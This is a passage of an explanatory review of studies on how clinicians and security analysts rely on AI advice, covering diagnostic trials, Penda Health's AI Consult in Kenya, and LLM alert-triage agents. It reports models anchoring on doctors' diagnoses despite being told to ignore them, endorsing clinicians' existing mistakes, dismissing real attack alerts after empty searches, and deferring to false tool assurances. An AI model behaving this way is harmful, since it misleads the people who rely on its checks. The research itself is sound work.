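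Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI. They showed 457 clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. The AI was a diagnostic model with image-based explanations, not a language model. Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without it. A standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

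Counting how often doctors agree with a wrong suggestion exaggerates its influence, because doctors sometimes make the same mistake unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o and more than 1,000 clinical guidelines listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if not. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant raised how often the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6% of consultations. One of the researchers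 works for the company that makes the assistant.

### Whether explanations expose errors

Jabbour's team also tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. Half of the participants saw an image showing what had influenced the prediction. The biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Accuracy still fell 9.1 points below the baseline, compared with 11.3 points without explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. This supports the philosophical doubts about added explanations, at least for images.

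Written reasons might work better, because they contain claims that a doctor can dispute. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats of GPT-4 advice on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, either without AI or with advice in one of the formats. The last column of the table covers cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

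| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

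Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors, but their figures give only limited support for this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw hardly any explanation. GPT-4 also made better diagnoses when it wrote out its reasoning, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning had better advice. The reasoning format kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted for this, but it made no significant difference in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format most affected GPT-4's diagnoses, so it isn't decisive either.

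The clearer result is that when the first entry in the ranked list was wrong, radiologists followed it much more often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities seems complete, so doctors stop considering others. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so other cases could give a different result.

Showing the model's searches and other tool use makes doctors more willing to believe it. Three physicians in the study by Yan and colleagues preferred o3's reasoning with visible tool use in 84% of 315 cases. They also ranked its final answers above those of the same model without tools, but they still ranked some wrong answers first. The study recorded only what the physicians said they would adopt. Bokov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations with significant errors still increased physicians'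 agreement with a diagnosis.

### Asking for a first or second opinion

Whether the doctor or the model answers first affects both of them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) that simply giving doctors access to GPT-4 hardly helped. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the doctors' scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

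In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases but instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. They randomised 70 US doctors to see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 87%. The second-opinion group scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion, which is the trial's figure for doctors without AI, so their improvement may partly reflect the opportunity to reconsider their answers. On the final diagnosis and next steps, this group's score rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%.

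A doctor who sees an AI's answer first can anchor on it, meaning that she stays too close to its suggestion. Everett and colleagues found that the AI can also anchor on the doctor's answer. In sampled cases where the AI gave a second opinion, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. When the AI answered first, the figure was 3%. Agreement from a model that has already seen her diagnoses is therefore poor confirmation. She can avoid both kinds of anchoring by writing down her diagnosis before she consults the AI and not including it in her question. Doctors in Chanda's study worked this way and improved, but no trial has directly compared this arrangement with the two that Everett tested.

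### What a doctor can learn about one answer

A model's stated confidence may help readers judge whether a particular answer is right. But a model writes "90% sure" as it writes any other text, so the number need not match the probability it calculated for its answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 was right 82% to 84% of the time, and its average stated confidence was slightly lower than its accuracy. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were overconfident. As with risk scores, a model's confidence can match its accuracy on average without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

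Another clue is abstention, when a model declines to answer. Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The five models differed widely in how often they chose this option, and some kept picking a wrong answer with high confidence. Abstention also depends heavily on how the option is worded. In *CLEAR* (2026), when the correct answer was missing, GPT-5.2 abstained in more than half of cases if it could choose "none of the above", but in only 25% if the option was "I don't know". Getting an answer from a model is therefore little evidence that it had enough information. A doctor who asks a model to choose from a list of diagnoses should at least add "none of these".

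She can also ask the same question again in a new conversation. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and Everett and colleagues saw different assessments of the same case. Agreement is harder to interpret. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, three would all be wrong less than 1% of the time. But a model that has learned something false may repeat the mistake every time. Some systems are also set to return the same answer to the same question, so asking them again adds no information. Bokov and colleagues warn that even a discussion among several models can suppress a correct minority view, so consensus doesn't show that the advice is good.

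Asking models from different companies should reduce shared errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the Pakistani trial, reports a trial of a signal based on this idea. The researchers gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was deliberately wrong in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on how three models from different families rated the advice on average. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

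This is the best evidence that a quick signal can help doctors reject wrong advice, but the trial did not test the two cues separately. It also used errors that people had inserted, which other models may catch more easily than natural errors they might make themselves. The newest model in any of these tests of confidence, abstention and agreement is GPT-5.2, and its successors may behave differently.

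Finally, a doctor can check the facts and sources in the answer. One participant in Everett's trial noticed that the AI had reported a fever when the patient's recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold. Errors like this are easy to catch because the evidence is in the chart. Checking a medical claim takes longer, and how much longer depends on the kind of reference cited.

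### Which checks save time

*The Provenance Gap* estimates the time needed to check references, and Goh's trial gives the time doctors took to solve a written case without AI:

| Task | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Looking up one PubMed number (the index number of a medical article) by computer | Under 10 seconds |
| Finding one reference given as author and year, and checking that it supports the claim | 2–5 minutes |
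| Doing the same for five references | 10–25 minutes |
| Solving a written case without AI | 9.4 minutes |

A doctor can read a confidence figure or a ready-made traffic-light rating in seconds. Looking up a PubMed number is also quick, but it shows only that the article exists. Tracing one important reference takes less time than solving the case, but tracing all five takes longer, so few doctors will do it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

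Retrieval makes the check faster by putting the passage on the screen. Chanda and colleagues expected their 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes each, including the doctor's first answer. But this quick check of whether the passage supported CORA's answer misled doctors in 15 of 23 decisions. Doctors could apply a stricter check by also asking whether the passage rules out their own answer, since a passage that fits both answers is no reason to switch.

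A doctor could save effort by checking only when she and the model disagree. In Chanda's study, the doctor's first answer and CORA's were both right in 473 of 736 decisions, so this rule would have avoided at least 64% of the checks. It would have missed at most the 44 decisions (6%) in which both were wrong. But she has to solve the case herself first, so she can't be faster than if she worked alone.

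The trials have not found that AI advice reliably saves time, even when doctors don't check it thoroughly. In Goh's trial, doctors took 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the same cases, doctors in Everett's trial took 631 seconds when the AI answered first and 688 when it answered second. In the Spanish simulation, consultations with the assistant were 10.7% longer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies and found an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with a confidence interval from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower.

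## A language model checking clinicians' work in Kenyan clinics

In most experiments on language-model advice, doctors work through written cases. Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model with real patients since 2024. Its clinics rely on clinical officers, who train for three years, complete an internship, and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the model, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

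### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and over eight months they did so in 21.7% of visits. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* warns that overconfident clinicians, who may most need a check, underuse this kind of tool.

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that nobody has to ask. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

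1. The clinician fills in a key field of the patient's record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs) and moves on to another.
2. The software sends GPT-4o everything entered so far, along with a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of problems at each level of severity.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
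4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for a moderate concern, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or leave. Red, for a critical one, is a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, although she can still keep her plan.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the checks right. It first tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also decided that a fast answer was more useful than a better one from a slower reasoning model.

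The tool interrupts only for serious problems, to limit alert fatigue. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts so often that Penda relaxed the rule, though missing vital signs still trigger one. The tool shows a green tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given the tool to about half the clinicians. Ten of the 18 authors worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the 108 physicians who rated the care. These physicians read a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had it.

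That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. It also implies that the raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that the unusually high error rates and a non-standard measure may have inflated the benefit. When two raters scored the same treatment on a five-point scale, their scores were within one point of each other only 67% of the time.

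Random disagreement among the raters would not favour the AI group, but fuller notes might, because they can make the same care look better. The raters saw only the record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warned against "premature celebration" of the study in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

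### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2025 study, then tested the tool's effect on patients. Their trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits to develop the tool but had no role in the trial.

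The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which patients' clinicians had used AI.

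| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The AI group had slightly more failures, but the trial's main estimate, which adjusts for clinic and clinical officer, favours AI. An odds ratio compares the odds of failure in the two groups, and a value below 1 means lower odds with AI. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 45% lower odds of failure with AI to 8% higher.

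Adjustment can reverse a result in this way when one group has more of its patients in places where failure is common. In this invented example, AI reduces failures by a quarter at both clinics:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

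The AI group looks worse in the bottom row only because three-quarters of its patients were at the clinic with sicker patients. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their data, but something similar probably happened. They randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group's and 13% of the other group's.

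The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, though it depends on the statistical model and is still compatible with no effect. Michigan Public reported it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which would not tell a reader that the AI group had more failures before adjustment. The estimates for individual clinics favoured AI at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical model used for them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

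### Why a modest benefit is hard to detect

At a failure rate of 2%, a group of 4,650 patients would have about 93 failures. If AI prevented a quarter of them, 70 would remain. But two groups given identical care could easily differ by 25 failures by chance, so a trial of this size would probably miss such a benefit.

The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

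where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with AI, and 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients. Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar results, and Agweyu's team allowed for this by increasing the total by half. With a 2% failure rate without AI, the totals for both groups together would be:

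| Failure rate with AI | Reduction | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 50% | About 7,000 |
| 1.5% | 25% | About 32,000 |
| 1.8% | 10% | About 220,000 |

If failures were ten times as common, about 2,700 patients would be enough to detect a 25% reduction.

The team based its plan on the first row and added patients to cover dropouts. The failure rate without AI was 2.0%, as planned, although the team writes that failures were rarer than expected. The difficulty was that they had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. The confidence interval makes a benefit that large unlikely. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

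The comparison group may also have been better than clinicians who had never seen the tool. The trial began in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already used AI Consult. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool made fewer mistakes over time, even before it warned them. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. If clinicians kept those habits, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

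### Good advice left unused

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs that had come with a red alert. They rated 918 of them (92%) definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 (4%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They then judged whether the clinician's decision to follow the advice or not was justified:

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
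|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed part of it | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, and the panel considered 716 of all their decisions (71.6%) unjustified. Clinicians had followed the advice in full in only 15 of these and had ignored some or all of it in the other 701. Most of the advice they ignored must have been good, since only 82 outputs were neutral or worse. Under-reliance was therefore far more common at Penda than over-reliance, which researchers have learned to worry about from experiments with deliberately wrong answers.

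A patient can be harmed just as much when a correct warning is hidden as when it is ignored. In the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The clinician may never have seen them, because red alerts did not yet display reliably. In the comparison group, where the software ran without showing its output, a young adult with chest pain died after hidden alerts had recommended examining the heart and lungs more closely.

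The click-to-ask version had shown a worse pattern. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician review of 1,469 visits from 2024. In 362 of them, a clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice. By the study's count, clinicians acted on 22% of beneficial advice but 58% of harmful advice. They may not have preferred bad advice, because when the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had often endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Following such advice means leaving the plan unchanged, whereas following a correction takes effort and an admission of error.

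Management can change how clinicians respond. In the first month of the 2025 study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then appointed enthusiasts at each clinic, coached individuals and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Some of the fall could be due to clinicians learning what to write to turn the light green, but the reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% to 13%. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, which may be one reason clinicians left so much of it unused.

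However, the panel judged from the record, and a clinician may have had good reasons that she didn't write down. Advice can be safe and appropriate in general but not worth following for a particular patient. One clinician told Korom's team that the tool advised against injections even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

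### Better notes and unchanged outcomes

The trial's panel rated 2,000 records and found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes with AI. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as high on each. These ratings are process measures, which record what clinicians do. Treatment failure, the trial's measure of what happened to patients, did not measurably change.

Mateen calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. His co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. The researchers think better processes may eventually lead to better health. They also call the tool safe because reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse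 events to it, but they acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, is more sceptical. "The process improved, but the outcome did not," he writes in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He argues that hospitals spent decades adopting quality measures that were easy to record, some of which had little to do with whether patients got better, and that evaluations of AI may repeat the mistake.

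A study in Nigeria gives his argument some support. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics wrote a plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without being told which was which. The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. The doctors found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones.

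Academic physicians who only read the notes assessed a subset of 59 patients, chosen because the doctors who examined them had seen serious problems or large changes. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. For the same patients, the examining doctors saw no significant improvement. The feedback also led health workers to order 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infection, but each set of extra tests found only one case. Abaluck and colleagues criticise studies like Korom's because reviewers of a record cannot see what the clinician missed or left out.

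The academics may still have been right about some patients. Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure, where the academics saw more long-term benefit in the model's advice than the treating doctors did. The Nigerian workers also had less training than Penda's clinical officers, and their plans were never used to treat patients.

Penda's results suggest that more than the notes may have improved. Antibiotic costs were 15 cents per patient lower with AI, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run. But the researchers added that analysis after the trial, and they found no clear difference in how often feverish patients received antibiotics (76% with AI, 79% without). The better ratings are reasonable evidence that clinicians recorded more and planned somewhat better, but weak evidence that patients benefited.

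Agweyu and colleagues suggest that 14 days may have been too short to see some benefits. Treating high blood pressure, for example, prevents strokes years later. But clinicians with AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without it, so the trial shows no sign of a delayed benefit from those diagnoses. A delayed benefit is harder to rule out for rarer conditions. Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had missed it, a phone call two weeks later might well have revealed nothing wrong.

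## Sorting alarms in computer security

When an alert appears at one of Penda's clinics, the clinician can look at the patient again, but a computer-security analyst usually has only more computer records to check. She works in a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's network, often around the clock. Software collects logs from computers, email systems and firewalls and raises an alert when something resembles an intrusion or departs from normal behaviour. The analyst then does the first sorting, or triage. She either escalates the alert to a more experienced colleague or closes it as harmless, in which case it may never be reviewed again.

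In a hospital, a missed intrusion can put patients at risk. In May 2021, criminals encrypted much of the computer network of Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), and demanded a ransom. Staff lost access to patient records and laboratory systems and had to use pen and paper. Hospitals postponed appointments, including radiotherapy. A review by the consultancy PwC for the HSE found that the intruders had been in the network for eight weeks. Antivirus software had detected their tools on the first infected computer in March, but it was set only to monitor threats, not block them. The day before the encryption, the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed the security team about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems. The team asked colleagues to restart the servers, but nobody opened a full investigation.

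### Why most alerts are false

Warnings like these are easy to pick out afterwards. On the day, they compete with many others, most of them false, and the reason is largely arithmetic. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked it out for an imaginary office with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that its computers produce 1,000,000 log records a day, that two intrusions occur, and that each leaves traces in ten records. If *d* is the share of intrusive records that the detector flags and *f* is the share of harmless records that it flags, the result follows in six lines:

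1. Intrusive records per day = 2 × 10 = 20
2. Base rate = 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002
3. Harmless share = 1 − 0.00002 = 0.99998
4. Correct alerts, as a share of all records = 0.00002 × *d*
5. False alerts, as a share of all records = 0.99998 × *f*
6. Share of alerts that are correct = 0.00002*d* / (0.00002*d* + 0.99998*f*)

The last line is the formula for positive predictive value with Axelsson's numbers in it. The false-alarm rate *f* has a multiplier about 50,000 times as large as that of *d*, so it dominates the result:

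| Harmless records flagged | False alerts per day | Correct alerts if *d* = 100% | Correct alerts if *d* = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10 | 67% | 58% |

Even with a specificity of 99.9%, 98% of a detector's alerts would be false because attacks are so rare. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate of attacks. Axelsson doubted that any detector could achieve a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch more than half of intrusions. He also believed that if few alerts were correct, the security officer would soon learn to ignore them all, even if she had time to investigate each one.

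The absence of an alert is much less trustworthy than it looks. With *d* at 70%, more than 99.999% of the unflagged records are harmless, but attacks are so rare that the figure would be 99.998% without the detector.

Axelsson's inputs were assumptions, and his argument applies most strongly to detectors that judge each record separately. Combining several weak signs about the same person or machine can help a great deal. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated network modelled on Google's, with about 415,000 events a day. Rules that judged single events found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A method that combined signals found 49% of attacks with at most ten false alarms a day.

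### How analysts judge alerts

Field studies suggest that false alarms are common in practice too, though there is no agreed definition of one. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 staff at seven operations centres for *99% False Positives*. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate that 99% of his team's alarms were false, though he said they still had to look at them. In the survey, one respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

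Most of that 99% were what analysts call benign triggers, in which the software correctly detects what it was designed to detect but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One centre received floods of alerts about outdated versions of Java, all accurate, from companies that had reasons to keep using them. One of its customers sold folding tables, and each sale set off an alarm because the product's name matched a database command. The distinction between benign triggers and false positives may help explain why an earlier interview study found that practitioners did not consider false positives a major problem. It also limits what better detection can fix, since a more accurate detector would still report the outdated Java.

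An analyst has to know the organisation to recognise a benign trigger. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees needed to know what each machine was for, who owned it and what had recently changed. One team investigated a surge of unusual traffic before learning that coworkers had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another was puzzled by a network that went quiet every Friday, until someone realised that the customer's working week explained it. A third traced suspicious connections to a company that their customer had just bought. Analysts who work for outside firms may never get this information, and government clients sometimes classify their network diagrams.

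Analysts come to dismiss whole classes of alert, partly from experience and partly because the alerts include so little explanation. One incident responder said he could not respect a tool that gave no reason for its alarms. Such scepticism may have contributed to the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. Analysts in Bangalore passed an alarm from new detection software to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action.

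Teams also deliberately suppress rules that keep firing on harmless activity. This makes the queue manageable, but it tunes the system to the attacks and network the team already knows. In Canale's simulation, tuned rules lost about two-thirds of their sensitivity to types of attack added after the tuning.

Analysts may also be right about an alert without knowing why. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European centre six cases from their own network. The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. The study is small, but the gap matters because an analyst who closes an alert for the wrong reason may later close a similar one caused by an attack.

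### Language models as triage analysts

A language model can read an alert, search the logs and write its conclusion in seconds. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of the alerts in one dataset, including all the false ones, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%. But the dataset had only 50 false alerts, so a model that wrongly escalated 5% of false alerts would still have about a one in thirteen chance of getting all 50 right. In a real queue with 10,000 false alerts, that model would escalate about 500 of them. The test also gave the models the relevant network data, which an analyst has to find.

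In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common ways of organising a model's search for evidence when it investigates an alert. They replayed four days of recorded activity and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. All five designs used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

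Many of the errors followed a search that found nothing. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that a model searched in the wrong place, but the models often treated it as evidence that nothing was wrong.

Tsegai's team then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent investigates and commits to a conclusion, a second challenges it and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts (7 of 225) and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It cost about 11 cents per alert.

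This large improvement came on a test that was easier than it looks. Two types of web-server error accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Anyone who knew this could have escalated those two types and beaten AIDA without a language model. The other five attack alerts came from later or rarer stages of the attack, and AIDA missed four of them. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, but a system can catch nearly all the alerts from an attack and still miss the ones that matter most. AIDA also caught 95% of the attack alerts in a second recorded attack.

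Canale found a similar trade-off with newer models. A language model removed 90% of the false alarms it reviewed, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. If these rates applied to a queue of 1,000 alerts, ten of them real, the model would pass on 99 false alerts and about six real ones. The share of correct alerts would rise from 1% to about 6%, but the analyst would never see the other four or so attacks.

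The results improved when Canale limited what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close only some of the rest. The whole system found 61% of attacks with about six false alarms a day, and the model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three new simulations, it wrongly closed four. Most of the missed attacks therefore never reached the model, so a better model would not have caught them.

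### Time saved and wrong advice

AIDA would have cut an analyst's queue from 1,247 alerts to 230, but only if nobody rechecked the other 1,017. Tsegai and colleagues did not measure how much work it would save in practice, and they recommend human review of important decisions. The clearest reports of saved time concern other tasks. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. The practitioners valued language models mainly for summarising threat reports and writing up incidents, and most were unwilling to let a model make core security decisions. The paper also cites a study of 45 analysts at one centre who, over ten months, mostly asked a language model to help them understand something rather than to make a high-stakes decision.

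Experiments with security advice show some of the same over-reliance as those with doctors. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), participants classified emails and network activity with help from a language model. They were more likely to follow its advice when it sounded definite, even if it was wrong, and they sometimes ignored cautious advice that was right. On the network task, the model was right 56% of the time, wrong 13% and inconclusive in the rest.

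Thurner's interviewees rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks. One manager expected colleagues to keep skipping checks because the model had been right so far, until it was making decisions without anyone having agreed to that. A few practitioners admitted they did not always verify a model's output. Many wanted models to err towards raising false alarms, since an analyst can discard a false alarm but may never find a missed attack. This is sensible for any single alert, but by Axelsson's arithmetic, a team that accepts too many false alarms will fill its queue again.

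### One tool's output as another's evidence

Security software increasingly passes its results to a language model, so the model, like a human analyst, has to decide whether to believe the tool. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models defer too readily. They asked models to judge whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. Each piece came in two versions, one with the flaw and one after programmers had repaired it. The models also received notes from a tool that analyses code without running it. Some notes were true, while others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The models could have detected either kind of false note by reading the code.

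One model, deepseek-chat, gave the following results:

| Code and false note | Correct with true notes | Correct with the false note |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code, with an assurance that the check exists | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired code, with an alarm that the check is missing | 67% | 79% |

The false assurance made the model miss more flaws, while the false alarm made it more accurate. After an alarm, the model looked for the check and usually found it, whereas an assurance gave it a reason to move on. In its answers, the model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

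Liu and Gao then registered a prediction and tested it on seven more models. Six of the seven were swayed more by false assurances than by false alarms, and for four of them false assurances significantly reduced flaw detection, by 13 to 19 percentage points. But models that called almost everything flawed were hard to sway in either direction. The tool was built for the experiment, so its errors may differ from those of commercial products.

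This resembles the mammography experiment in which readers dismissed many of the software's wrong marks but overlooked cancers it had left unmarked. In both cases, reassurance led to less searching for problems. An empty log search may have had the same effect on the models that Tsegai's team tested.

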